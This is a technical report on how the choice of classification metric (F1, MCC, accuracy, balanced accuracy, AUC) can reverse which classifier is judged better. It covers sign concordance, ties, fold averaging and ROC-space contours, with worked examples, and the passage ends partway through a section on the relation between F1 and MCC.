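# Testing whether the choice of evaluation metric changes which classifier is judged better: sign concordance and its limits

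## Classifiers, metrics and conflicting verdicts

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or source files into those with a bug and those without. Researchers who propose a new classifier usually run it against older ones on the same data and score each with a metric. They have dozens of metrics to choose from, and two metrics can favour different classifiers even when the data and predictions are the same. Sign concordance measures how often two metrics agree. It is the share of classifier pairs, tested on the same data, in which the same classifier scores higher on both metrics. It uses only the sign of the difference between the two classifiers' scores, not its size.

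Most of this work concerns problems with two classes, one positive and one negative. The naming is a convention, though people nearly always use "positive" for the thing they are looking for, such as fraud, a disease or a bug.

### From scores to a confusion matrix

Many classifiers give each case a score, such as an estimated probability that a file contains a bug, and label the case positive if its score is at or above a threshold and negative otherwise. A lower threshold catches more of the positive cases but usually raises more false alarms, so one model with two different thresholds behaves like two different classifiers.

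The confusion matrix consists of four counts that describe a classifier's decisions on a test set. True positives (TP) are positive cases that the classifier flags, and false negatives (FN) are positive cases that it misses. False positives (FP) are negative cases that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are negative cases that it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly positive, (TP + FN) divided by the total. It is usually low in fraud detection and bug prediction.

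The test set fixes the number of positives and the number of negatives, as Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) point out in *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure*, so only two of the four counts can vary independently. Two classifiers tested on the same data can therefore differ only in how many positives they find and how many negatives they wrongly flag. A metric combines these two numbers into one, and there are many metrics because there are many ways to combine them.

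### What the common metrics count

The metrics below matter most for the rest of this report. Each ranges from 0 to 1, except MCC, which ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values are better.

| Metric | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | Which kind of error occurred |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | FP and TN |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | FN and TN |
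| Balanced accuracy | ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | Prevalence |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | TN |
| MCC | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | None of the four counts |
| AUC | Share of positive–negative pairs in which the positive case has the higher score | The threshold, and prevalence |

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. It counts a miss and a false alarm equally, and when one class is much bigger than the other, the result depends mostly on the bigger class. On a test set with 100 positives and 900 negatives, a rule that never predicts the positive class has an accuracy of 0.900. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, describe a classifier tested on a set with the same make-up. It finds 80 of the 100 positives but raises 90 false alarms, so its accuracy is 0.890. Accuracy therefore ranks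 this fairly capable classifier below a rule that finds no positives.

Balanced accuracy addresses this by taking the share of correct decisions within each class and averaging the two. The do-nothing rule now scores 0.500 and the detector 0.850. A change in prevalence doesn't affect balanced accuracy as long as the classifier keeps the same success rate within each class.

Recall is the share of positive cases that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of the cases it flags that are positive. Precision depends heavily on prevalence. Baygin and colleagues held a classifier's success rate within each class fixed and reduced positive cases from half of the data to one in a thousand. Precision fell from 0.889 to 0.008 because there were far more negatives per positive to produce false alarms, although the classifier told the classes apart as well as before.

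F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that sits closer to the lower of the two. It ignores true negatives, which makes sense in information retrieval, where it originated, because users don't care how many irrelevant pages a search engine correctly left out. Yao and Shepperd (2021), in *The impact of using biased performance metrics on software defect prediction research*, argue that this omission makes much less sense for bugs, because a project manager wants to know which files are safe to leave alone.

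An earlier paper by the same pair, *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance* (Yao and Shepperd, 2020), illustrates how F1 ignores true negatives. Suppose TP, FP and FN are all 5. F1 is then 10/20, or 0.5, whatever the number of true negatives. With 5 true negatives, the classifier does no better than guessing, and MCC is 0. With 85, it identifies clean files well, and MCC is about 0.44.

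The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), also called phi, is the Pearson correlation between the true and predicted classes, coded as 0 or 1. Unlike F1, it uses all four confusion-matrix counts, and random guessing scores zero on average. It still varies with prevalence, and it is undefined when a classifier puts every case in the same class, because the denominator is then zero.

AUC is computed from the classifier's scores, not from a single confusion matrix. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, and AUC is the area under that curve. It can also be computed by pairing every positive case with every negative case. If W is the number of pairs in which the positive case has the higher score and T is the number of ties, AUC is (W + ½T) divided by the number of pairs. The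 test set above has 90,000 such pairs. An AUC of 0.5 means that the scores separate the classes no better than chance. Hand and colleagues leave AUC out of their comparison of metrics because it may rank classifiers differently from how they would rank at the threshold used in practice.

### One pair of classifiers, two verdicts

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, label the test set of 100 positives and 900 negatives. A flags 120 cases, of which 60 are true positives and 60 are false positives, so it misses 40 positives and correctly leaves 840 negatives unflagged. B is more cautious and flags only 36 cases, of which 32 are true positives and 4 are false positives. It misses 68 positives and correctly leaves 896 negatives unflagged.

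| Metric | Classifier A | Classifier B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60/100 = 0.600 | 32/100 = 0.320 | A |
| Precision | 60/120 = 0.500 | 32/36 = 0.889 | B |
| Accuracy | (60 + 840)/1,000 = 0.900 | (32 + 896)/1,000 = 0.928 | B |
| Balanced accuracy | (0.600 + 0.933)/2 = 0.767 | (0.320 + 0.996)/2 = 0.658 | A |
| F1 | 120/(120 + 60 + 40) = 0.545 | 64/(64 + 4 + 68) = 0.471 | A |
| MCC | 48,000/97,488 = 0.492 | 28,400/55,887 = 0.508 | B |

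In the MCC row, the numerator for A is 60 × 840 − 60 × 40 = 48,000, and the denominator is the square root of 120 × 100 × 900 × 880. For B, the numerator is 32 × 896 − 4 × 68 = 28,400, and the denominator is the square root of 36 × 100 × 900 × 964.

A comparison is concordant when both metrics are higher for the same classifier, and discordant when they are higher for different ones. On this pair, F1 and balanced accuracy are concordant because both are higher for A. F1 and MCC are discordant because MCC is higher for B. Someone who reported only F1 would therefore recommend A, and someone who reported only MCC would recommend B, from the same predictions.

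A flags 84 more cases than B, of which 28 are true positives and 56 are false alarms. The metrics differ on whether the extra true positives outweigh the extra false alarms. *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) gives a general formula that explains part of this difference. Accuracy, balanced accuracy, precision, recall and F1 can each be written as a weighted count of correct outcomes divided by a weighted count of all outcomes, and they differ only in the weights. Accuracy weights every case the same, so the 28 extra true positives do not make up for the 56 extra false alarms. Balanced accuracy gives each class the same total weight. With nine negatives for every positive, each positive case counts nine times as much as a negative one, so the 28 extra true positives are worth 252 against 56 for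 the false alarms. F1 gives true negatives no weight. MCC, which favors B, is not among the scores the paper lists, and the reason it favors B is harder to see from its formula.

The table omits AUC because it cannot be calculated from the counts. A and B could be the same model with a lenient and a strict threshold, in which case their AUCs would be identical.

The numbers for A and B are invented, but similar conflicts are easy to find in real data. Hand and colleagues trained a decision tree, a logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector machine on each of two public data sets and ranked the four methods under ten metrics. A method's rank could change radically with the metric. In a separate simulation, they found the best straight boundary between two clouds of points under each of three metrics: MCC, error rate (one minus accuracy) and F1. The three boundaries lay at quite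 different angles. So the metric can affect which classifier a researcher builds as well as which one is judged better.

### Conclusion instability and the habits of research fields

A single reversed pair shows only that reversals are possible. Their importance to a research field depends on whether they occur often enough to change the conclusions of its papers. If F1 and MCC rank two classifiers differently in one comparison in a thousand, readers can ignore the choice between the metrics. But many published recommendations depend on that choice if it reverses one comparison in five, and researchers may have made it out of habit.

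Habit seems to play a large part in the choice of metric. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) reviewed recent shared tasks, competitions in which several teams tackle the same problem, and found that the reasons given for the chosen metric were often unconvincing. A typical justification is that the labels are imbalanced, with no explanation of how the metric would help.

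Software engineering researchers use the term "conclusion instability" for findings that change with the method of study. The usual examples involve data. *Bellwethers* (2017), a paper on transferring predictors between projects, uses the term for conclusions that change suddenly as new data arrive. In *On the Time-Based Conclusion Stability of Cross-Project Defect Prediction Models*, Bangash, Sahar and colleagues (2019) trained five bug prediction methods on past software releases, tested them on later ones, and found that performance varied with the period they tested.

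The metric can also be a source of instability, as the field found before the argument over F1. Shepperd and MacDonell (2012), in *Evaluating Prediction Systems in Software Project Estimation*, examined a popular measure of how well a method predicts project effort, which divides each error by the true value. Predicting 100 for a project that took 10 gives an error of 900%, while predicting 10 for a project that took 100 gives only 90%, although both predictions miss by 90. The measure therefore favours methods that guess low. When they reanalysed a 1997 comparison on 18 telecoms projects, to which Shepperd had contributed, a test on the raw errors reversed the published preference for estimation by analogy over regression. This is a single case, which they acknowledge choosing by hand, but it shows a reversal in a refereed result, whereas the reversal with A and B is only theoretical.

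In 2020 Yao and Shepperd applied the term "conclusion instability" to classifier metrics, asking how much of it there is between F1 and MCC. Their follow-up paper a year later reported that about 22% of published comparisons reverse when the metric changes.

How much a figure like that matters to a given field depends on which metrics its papers report, and this varies considerably. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), Flores, Schiff and colleagues had a language model read 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Among the papers with two-class classifiers, accuracy appeared in 55.8% at ICML, a general machine learning conference, 61.3% at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, and 33.6% at CHIL, which covers machine learning in health. AUC appeared in 78.8% of the CHIL papers, and F1 stayed below 25% at all three conferences. A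 second, stronger model confirmed the broad pattern, and the researchers checked a handful of papers by hand and found the labels for accuracy and AUC reliable. They did not include MCC or balanced accuracy in the model's list of metrics, so the survey does not show how common those are.

Bug prediction papers use a different mix of metrics again. *An audit of machine learning experiments on software defect prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 101 papers from 2019 to 2023, 97 of which dealt with classifiers. Among those 97, F1 was the most common metric (62.9%), followed by AUC (54.6%). Accuracy was used in 39.2%, and MCC in only 17 papers. Conflicts between F1 and MCC therefore matter a great deal for this literature but little for CHIL, where it would be more useful to know how often AUC and accuracy disagree.

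Reporting several metrics does not solve the problem. The typical paper in the audit compared five prediction methods on ten data sets with three metrics, which gives 150 results. Destefanis and colleagues note that when the metrics are discordant, it is unclear how to interpret the paper's findings.

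## Turning tables of results into an agreement rate

Researchers who compare classifiers usually print the scores in a table, with a row for each data set and a column for each classifier. If they scored the same runs with two metrics, a reader can work out how often the metrics agree without running an experiment. Yao and Shepperd set out the method in their 2020 paper:

1. Choose two metrics that the researchers computed for the same classifiers on the same data sets.
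2. Within each data set, pair every classifier with every other one.
3. For each pair, subtract one classifier's score from the other's under each metric, and keep only the sign of the difference.
4. Count the pairs in which the two signs match, and divide by the number of pairs.

For two classifiers A and B, with F1 and MCC as the metrics, the comparison is concordant if

sgn(F1 of A − F1 of B) = sgn(MCC of A − MCC of B)

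where sgn is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. It makes no difference which classifier comes first, because swapping them flips both signs. Higher scores do have to be better under both metrics. In *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), for example, one of the four metrics is the Brier score, which measures the error in predicted probabilities, and it enters the comparison as 1 minus its value.

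A table with t classifiers gives t(t − 1)/2 pairs on each data set, so d data sets give d × t(t − 1)/2 comparisons. Three classifiers on two data sets give six comparisons, and five classifiers on ten data sets give 100. The count rises roughly with the square of the number of classifiers, so in an analysis that pools many papers, one large benchmark can outweigh dozens of small ones. The pairs also overlap because each classifier appears in several of them, which affects the margin of error.

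Each pair consists of two classifiers tested on the same data set, because many metrics depend on prevalence. If one classifier has an F1 of 0.6 on a balanced data set and another has 0.4 on a data set with few positives, the difference between the data sets may explain the whole gap.

### A worked example

Yao and Shepperd illustrate the method in their 2021 paper with invented scores for two standard methods, logistic regression and naive Bayes.

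| Data set | Metric | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| 1 | MCC | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 2 | F1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| 2 | MCC | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 |

On data set 1 both differences are negative, so naive Bayes scores higher on both metrics and the comparison is concordant. On data set 2 naive Bayes scores higher on F1 but logistic regression scores higher on MCC, so the comparison is discordant. The concordance rate is 1/2, or 50%. This rate does not account for the size of the differences on data set 2, where naive Bayes leads by 0.5 on F1 and trails by only 0.1 on MCC.

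Averaging over the data sets first would hide the reversal. Naive Bayes would then be ahead on both metrics, with a mean F1 of 0.75 and a mean MCC of 0.35, against 0.40 and 0.30 for logistic regression. The single remaining comparison would be concordant, giving an agreement rate of 100%.

### Unrelated verdicts agree half the time

If two people each toss a coin to decide whether A or B is the better classifier, they will agree about half the time. We would likewise expect a concordance rate of 50% from two metrics whose rankings are unrelated. A rate of 0% would mean that the metrics always ranked the classifiers in opposite orders, so one ranking could be predicted perfectly from the other.

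Agreement rates can be close to 0%. In *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022) took a model that predicts rain for a weather service and treated it as six classifiers by applying six probability thresholds. Accuracy and balanced accuracy disagreed in 96.5% of comparisons. Accuracy tended to be higher at the higher thresholds, where the model predicts rain less often, and balanced accuracy at the lower ones.

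Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how similar two rankings are, puts the same information on a scale where unrelated verdicts score zero. It is the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant pairs. If there are no ties, the two shares add up to 1, so

tau = 2 × concordance − 1, and concordance = (1 + tau)/2

A concordance rate of 78% corresponds to a tau of 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56. The rate is 56% of the way from the 50% expected by chance to perfect agreement.

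Tau and the agreement rate are easy to confuse. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) states that a tau of 0.8 means 80% of pairwise model comparisons agree, but the usual formula gives 90%. *A relationship between the incremental values of area under the ROC curve* (Zhou, Zhe and colleagues, 2021) uses "concordance" for the share of concordant cases minus the share of discordant ones, which is tau's scale. In one of its comparisons, about 97% of cases were concordant and 3% discordant, and the score was 0.93 after rounding. Reading that score as a 93% agreement rate would put disagreement between the metrics at 7%, about twice the actual rate.

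Recent work often uses tau. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026) studies models that predict how cells respond when a gene is altered. It ranks the models under each metric and computes a version of tau separately for each data set and test split, then averages over the splits and gives each data set equal weight. Tau between two of the metrics, overlap and precision, fell from 0.83 to 0.03 as the number of genes in the evaluation rose from 50 to 4,000. If there were no ties, concordance fell from about 92% to 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

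Giving each data set equal weight can produce a very different agreement rate from pooling all the pairs. Suppose three classifiers on one data set give three pairs, all concordant, and sixteen classifiers on another give 120 pairs, of which 60 are concordant. The average of the two rates is 75%, while the pooled rate is 63/123, or 51%.

The 50% level also assumes that neither classifier in a pair is more likely to be judged better. Zhou and colleagues compared a risk model with an extended version of it in 3,200 theoretical scenarios. AUC fell in only 29 of these, and average precision, the area under a curve of precision against recall, fell in 389. If the two metrics ranked the extended model higher that often but were otherwise unrelated, they would agree about 87% of the time (0.991 × 0.878 + 0.009 × 0.122). When researchers mostly compare a strong new method with a weak old one, a high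 agreement rate may therefore be little guide to whether the metrics would agree on two evenly matched classifiers.

Some researchers define concordance differently. *FILM* (2025), a paper on learning from imbalanced data, defines two metrics as concordant on an experiment if the same technique scores highest on both. If two metrics rank ten techniques identically except that the top two swap places, they agree on 44 of the 45 pairs but are discordant by this definition. If they share a winner but rank the other nine techniques in opposite orders, they are concordant even though they agree on only nine pairs.

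### Ties

Two classifiers often tie on one or both metrics, and researchers treat these ties in different ways. We can add a tie to the worked example by including a random forest with an F1 of 0.6 and an MCC of 0.6 on data set 1, and an F1 of 0.4 and an MCC of 0.3 on data set 2. There are now six comparisons, of which three are concordant and two are discordant. In the sixth, on data set 1, naive Bayes leads the random forest on F1 by 0.7 to 0.6, but both have an MCC of 0.6.

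Under the sign formula, this sixth comparison is a mismatch because one sign is +1 and the other is 0. A tie on both metrics would be a match. Gösgens and colleagues define consistency in the same way.

Zhou and colleagues use a different rule. They always compare a new model with an existing one, so they count a difference of zero in favour of the existing model. If naive Bayes is the existing model, the random forest beats it on neither metric and the comparison is concordant. If the random forest is the existing model, naive Bayes beats it on F1 but not on MCC, so the same scores are discordant. This rule makes sense when one of the models is already in use, but in most tables of classifiers the order is arbitrary.

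Ties can also be left out. Ling, Huang and Zhang, in *AUC* (2003), define the degree of consistency between two measures as the share of classifier pairs in which both measures rank the same classifier higher, out of all the pairs that both measures separate. This is the concordance rate without ties. They use the pairs tied on only one measure for a second figure, the degree of discriminancy, which is the number of pairs that only the first measure separates divided by the number that only the second separates. They call the first measure better if consistency is above 0.5 and discriminancy is above 1.

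They tested the definitions on AUC and accuracy by listing every possible ranking of small test sets. If cases of the same class are interchangeable, five positive and five negative cases can be ranked in 252 ways, which gives 31,626 pairs of rankings. The top five cases in each ranking are classified as positive. AUC and accuracy were higher for the same ranking in 19,742 pairs and for different rankings in 766. Only accuracy was tied in 9,416 pairs, only AUC in 618, and both in 1,084. The table shows the results of applying four tie rules to these pairs and to the six comparisons above.

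| Tie rule | Six comparisons | AUC and accuracy, 31,626 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out all ties | 3/5 = 60% | 96.3% |
| Sign formula: a tie on one metric is a mismatch, a tie on both is a match | 3/6 = 50% | 65.9% |
| Count every tie as half a match | 3.5/6 = 58% | 80.0% |
| Count everything except an outright reversal as a match | 4/6 = 67% | 97.6% |

The agreement rate for AUC and accuracy can be anywhere from 66% to 98% on the same data, depending on how ties are counted. Ties are common because accuracy can take only six values in this set-up, while AUC can take 26. The degree of discriminancy is 9,416/618, or 15.2, which Ling and colleagues regard as an advantage of AUC. They caution that a measure with more possible values isn't necessarily more discriminating. For example, a person's weight can take far more values than their number of siblings, but the two are unrelated.

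*Cleaning and Structuring the Label Space of the iMet Collection 2020* (2021), a paper on labelling images of artworks, restates the degree of consistency with "less than or equal to" where the original has "less than", without noting the change. Pairs tied only on the second measure now count as disagreements, while pairs tied only on the first are still dropped. This makes the degree asymmetric, though the paper describes it as symmetric. With the ten-case figures above, it would be 66.0% with AUC as the first measure and 93.4% with accuracy first.

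When there are ties, the conversion between tau and concordance also depends on the version of tau. For the same 31,626 pairs, dividing concordant minus discordant pairs by all pairs gives 0.60, which converts to the 80.0% in the table. Dividing by only the untied pairs gives Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, here 0.93, which converts to 96.3%. The common tie-corrected version, tau-b, is about 0.75 and converts to none of the four rates.

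Rounding can create ties but can't reverse an order. F1 and MCC were discordant on classifiers A and B in the first section, but to one decimal place all four scores are 0.5. The sign formula counts two ties as a match, so rounding turns this disagreement into an agreement. Even three decimals are not always enough. In *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, a neural network with calibrated probabilities came first on F1, but on the ranking metric nDCG it scored 0.7339 against 0.7343 for the uncalibrated version. Those two nDCG scores would tie at three decimals.

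Neither of the two papers by Yao and Shepperd discusses how to count ties, although the sign formula treats a pair tied on both metrics as concordant. In 2020 they excluded one otherwise suitable paper, partly because almost all of its comparisons were ties. It tested 16 classifiers on 52 data sets, which makes 6,240 comparisons, more than the 4,017 in their whole sample. If they had included it and all its comparisons had been ties on both metrics, the share of reversals would have fallen from 23% to about 9%. The exclusion seems sensible, since identical scores give no evidence about whether two metrics conflict. But readers can check how much the treatment of ties affects the result only if researchers report the numbers of concordant, discordant and tied pairs separately.

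### Undefined scores and the choice of positive class

Some scores in published tables are set by convention because the metric is undefined. Precision is undefined when a classifier flags nothing, because its denominator, TP + FP, is zero. Recall is undefined when the test set contains no positives. Forman and Scholz point out in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* that calculating F1 directly from the counts avoids most of these gaps. F1 is then zero for a classifier that misses every positive, and is undefined only when there are no positives and the classifier flags nothing.

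Yao and Shepperd found 235 F1 scores of exactly zero in their 2021 sample, about 0.9% of the total, and assumed that researchers had entered zero after a division by zero. (A footnote gives TN = 0 as the case in which F1 is undefined. This looks like a slip, since TN does not appear in the formula.)

MCC is undefined for a classifier that flags nothing, and how this is recorded can affect whether a comparison counts as discordant. Suppose someone records the MCC as zero and compares this classifier with one that has an F1 of 0.10 and an MCC of −0.05. F1 favours the second classifier and MCC favours the first, so the comparison is discordant. If the MCC had been left blank, the comparison could not be counted.

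The choice of positive class can also change whether two metrics agree. Gösgens and colleagues note that swapping the two classes changes F1 but not accuracy, balanced accuracy or MCC. If the 900 negatives become the positive class in the comparison of A and B, A has 840 true positives, 40 false positives and 60 false negatives, for an F1 of 1,680/1,780, or 0.944. B has 896, 68 and 4 respectively, for an F1 of 1,792/1,864, or 0.961. F1 now favours B, as MCC does with either choice of positive class, so the comparison changes from discordant to concordant even though the predictions are the same.

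One study in Yao and Shepperd's 2020 sample reported near-perfect F1 scores on data from a project called Log4j, with MCC around zero or below. Yao and Shepperd thought its authors might have made this kind of swap, treating the bug-free files as positive. Such scores could also occur without a swap, because more than 95% of the components in that data set were defective. A classifier that flags everything in a set with 95% positives has an F1 of 0.974.

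### Averaging over folds or pooling the counts

Many scores in results tables come from cross-validation. Researchers divide the data into several parts, called folds, train the classifier on all but one, test it on the remaining one, and repeat until each fold has been the test set. This produces one confusion matrix per fold. To get a single F1 from these matrices, they can average the F1 scores of the folds, calculate F1 from the mean precision and mean recall, or add up the counts from all the folds and calculate F1 once.

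Forman and Scholz show how much F1 can depend on the method used to combine it across folds. They ran a support vector machine over four folds of a text data set with 15 positives among 1,504 cases. Averaging the F1 scores gave 69%, averaging precision and recall first gave 73%, and pooling the counts gave 58%. In one fold, the classifier found all four positives but raised 13 false alarms. If another classifier scored 63% by every method, it would be worse than the support vector machine by averaged F1 but better by pooled F1, so two ways of computing F1 can be discordant.

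On another class of documents, the classifier flagged nothing in one of the four folds. Its F1 was 67% when that fold's F1 counted as zero, 77% when calculated from counts pooled across the folds, and 89% when the software skipped that fold.

Forman and Scholz simulated ten-fold cross-validation a million times, using classifiers whose true F1 they had set, to find out which method is most accurate. Pooling the counts gave almost no bias, while the other methods could be substantially biased when positives were rare. Averaging the F1 scores particularly penalises cautious classifiers, because they sometimes predict no positives in a fold and receive a zero. This biases comparisons towards classifiers with more false positives.

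If the folds are the same size, the average accuracy over folds equals the pooled accuracy, but the two figures can differ for AUC. In one example, the average AUC over four folds was 92%, but merging the scores from all the folds into one ranking gave 80%, because the four trained models did not score cases on a common scale. Forman and Scholz did not examine MCC, but it isn't a simple average over cases either, so averaging it over folds will generally give a different result from pooling.

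The method of combining results across folds affects a concordance rate most when it differs between the two metrics. If a paper averages F1 over the folds but computes MCC from pooled counts, some reversals may come from that difference rather than from the metrics themselves. Few papers give enough detail to tell. Forman and Scholz informally surveyed dozens of articles and found that most didn't specify their method. Version 3.6.1 of WEKA, a widely used machine learning package, used both methods for F1. Its Explorer pooled the counts, while its Experimenter averaged over the folds.

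## When two metrics can disagree about the same pair

Some reversals come from ties, conventions or averaging. The rest come from the metrics themselves and can occur only for certain kinds of pair. Because the test set fixes the number of positives (P) and negatives (N), recall (TP/P) and the false positive rate (FP/N) completely describe a classifier's decisions. Each classifier is therefore a point in ROC space, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. A perfect classifier is in the top left corner, one that flags nothing is in the bottom left, and one that flags everything is in the top right.

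*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Understanding Performances of Two-Class Classifiers* (2024) plots 74 classifiers in this way. The plot alone does not rank them all, but it does show which classifier is better in some pairs, because one point is above and to the left of the other.

### Dominance

One classifier dominates another if it finds at least as many positives with no more false alarms, and is strictly better on one of the two. With one exception, accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and MCC are all higher for the dominant classifier. This is easiest to see with the formulas in terms of TP and FP, where n is the total number of cases and k = TP + FP is the number flagged:

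- Accuracy = (TP + N − FP) / n
- Balanced accuracy = ½ × (TP/P + 1 − FP/N)
- F1 = 2TP / (P + TP + FP)
- MCC = (N × TP − P × FP) / √[P × N × k × (n − k)]

An extra true positive raises accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1, and an extra false alarm lowers all three. F1 behaves this way because an extra true positive adds 2 to the numerator and only 1 to the denominator of a fraction that is at most 1, while an extra false alarm increases only the denominator.

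The case of MCC is less obvious, because its denominator contains k, which changes with both counts. Gösgens and colleagues prove that in two-class problems, correcting one wrong prediction always raises MCC, as long as the true labels and the predicted labels each include both classes. A dominant classifier's counts differ from the other's only by such corrections, each of which turns a miss into a true positive or a false alarm into a true negative. Setting MCC to zero where it is undefined preserves the order.

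The exception is F1 when TP = 0. Two classifiers that find no positives both have an F1 of zero, even if one raises 5 false alarms and the other 50. The one with 5 scores better on the other three metrics, so F1 ties the pair but never reverses their order. Gösgens and colleagues list F1 among the metrics that always rise after a correction, but in this case it stays at zero when a false alarm is corrected.

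So whenever two of these metrics rank two classifiers in opposite orders, one classifier finds more positives and also raises more false alarms than the other. Classifiers A and B in the first section are such a pair.

### Classifiers that flag the same number of cases

Disagreement is also impossible if both classifiers flag the same number of cases. Once k is known, TP determines the rest of the confusion matrix: FP = k − TP, FN = P − TP and TN = N − k + TP. Substituting these gives

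- Accuracy = (N − k + 2TP) / n
- Balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP/P + (N − k + TP)/N]
- F1 = 2TP / (P + k)
- MCC = (n × TP − k × P) / √[k × P × N × (n − k)]

Only TP differs between the two classifiers, and each metric increases linearly with TP. The classifier with more true positives therefore scores higher on all four metrics, and if TP is equal, they tie on all of them. With 100 positives, 900 negatives and 120 flagged cases, each additional true positive adds 0.002 to accuracy, 0.0056 to balanced accuracy, 0.0091 to F1 and 0.0103 to MCC. This is a special case of dominance, since finding more positives with the same number of flags means raising fewer false alarms.

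In *Inconsistency among evaluation metrics in link prediction*, Bi, Jiao and colleagues (2024) study the task of guessing which connections are missing from a network. Each algorithm scores every pair of nodes with no known connection and predicts that the k highest-scoring pairs are linked, so all the algorithms in a comparison flag the same number of pairs. Bi and colleagues prove that precision, recall, accuracy, F1, MCC, specificity (TN/N) and Youden's index (recall plus specificity minus 1) then rank algorithms identically. They use precision to represent all seven in the rest of the study.

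In most other fields the number of cases a classifier flags is not fixed, and F1 and MCC can rank two classifiers in opposite orders only if they flag different numbers. The number often depends on a threshold, which Yao and Shepperd describe as "both flexible and arbitrary". Lavazza and Morasca (2022), in *Comparing φ and the F-measure as performance metrics for software-related classifications*, label a piece of software defective if its estimated probability of a defect is at least the prevalence of defects in the data set. If 10% of the files are defective, the threshold is 0.1, and a model will usually flag many more files than at the common default of 0.5.

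Two thresholds on the same model can form a discordant pair. *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) plots MCC and F1 at every threshold for one model, and MCC can rise and fall several times as the threshold changes. A reversal in a published table may therefore reflect the thresholds more than the models. Researchers who still have the scores can check this by making every model flag the same number of cases. The threshold metrics will then agree, but which model is better may depend on that number, since one model may have more positives in its top 50 cases and another in its top 200.

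### Contour lines

A contour line in ROC space joins the points where a metric has the same value. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* calls these iso-performance lines and derives them from the costs of errors. If misses and false alarms each have a fixed cost, classifiers with the same expected cost lie on a straight line. Its slope depends on the two costs and the class sizes, and lines closer to the top left have lower expected costs.

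With 100 positives and 900 negatives, one extra true positive offsets one extra false alarm under accuracy and nine under balanced accuracy. In ROC space, each metric's contours are parallel lines, with a slope of 9 for accuracy and 1 for balanced accuracy. If the classes are the same size, both slopes are 1 and the two metrics can't disagree.

The contours of F1 are also straight, but they fan out from a point outside the square, where recall is zero and the false positive rate is −P/N. *The Tile* (Piérard, Halin and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric construction for the contours of a family of metrics that includes accuracy, precision and F1. For each metric, with prevalence fixed, the contours are straight lines that are either parallel or meet at a single point.

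F1's contours fan out, so the number of false alarms that one extra true positive can offset depends on the current F1 score. Lavazza and Morasca show that F1 rises as long as each extra true positive comes with fewer than 2/F1 − 1 extra false alarms. This limit is 9 when F1 is 0.2, 3 when it is 0.5, and 1.5 when it is 0.8.

MCC has curved contours. Setting its formula equal to a constant and squaring both sides gives an ellipse through the bottom left and top right corners of the square. For a positive MCC, the contour is the part of the ellipse above the diagonal and inside the square. The limit on false alarms therefore changes along a contour.

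The table below lists classifiers that all have an F1 of 0.5 on a test set with 100 positives and 900 negatives, from one that predicts few positives to one that finds every positive.

| Cases flagged | TP | FP | F1 | MCC | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 34 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.544 | 0.932 | 0.669 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 0.500 | 0.477 | 0.920 | 0.689 |
| 140 | 60 | 80 | 0.500 | 0.442 | 0.880 | 0.756 |
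| 200 | 75 | 125 | 0.500 | 0.458 | 0.850 | 0.806 |
| 300 | 100 | 200 | 0.500 | 0.509 | 0.800 | 0.889 |

Down the table, accuracy falls steadily, balanced accuracy rises, and MCC falls and then recovers. For the classifier that flags 60 cases, MCC rises only if each extra true positive comes with fewer than about 1.7 extra false alarms. For the one that flags 200, the limit is about 3.9. The limit for F1 is 3 for both. Flagging more cases can therefore raise F1 but lower MCC among cautious classifiers, and the opposite can happen among lenient ones. MCC is higher for the cautious classifier B than for A because A has two extra false alarms for each extra true positive, which is within the limit for F1 but over the limit for MCC.

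A small change can turn these ties on F1 into reversals. Suppose the classifier that flags 140 cases finds 61 positives instead of 60, with 79 false alarms. Its F1 rises to 0.508 and its MCC to 0.452. It now has a higher F1 but a lower MCC than each of the other four classifiers, both those that flag fewer cases and those that flag more.

We can find the classifiers that would form a discordant pair with a given one by drawing the contours of both metrics through its point. Points above both contours are better on both metrics, and points below both are worse. The discordant classifiers lie between the contours, above one and below the other. If the contours have similar slopes, this region is thin and few classifiers fall into it. If one metric is an increasing function of the other, their contours are identical and there is no such region. F1 and the Jaccard coefficient, TP/(TP + FP + FN),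 are related in this way, as are balanced accuracy and Youden's index.

Whether the region matters also depends on where the classifiers are. F1 combines precision and recall, but Piérard and colleagues note that it sometimes ranks a set of classifiers exactly as precision or recall alone would. In that case, none of the classifiers falls in the region between the contours of F1 and that metric.

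### How F1, MCC and prevalence are related

Lavazza and Morasca give an exact relation between F1 and MCC. If ρ is prevalence and σ is the share of cases that the classifier flags, then

MCC = [(ρ + σ) × F1 − 2ρσ] / [2 × √(ρ(1 − ρ)σ(1 − σ))]

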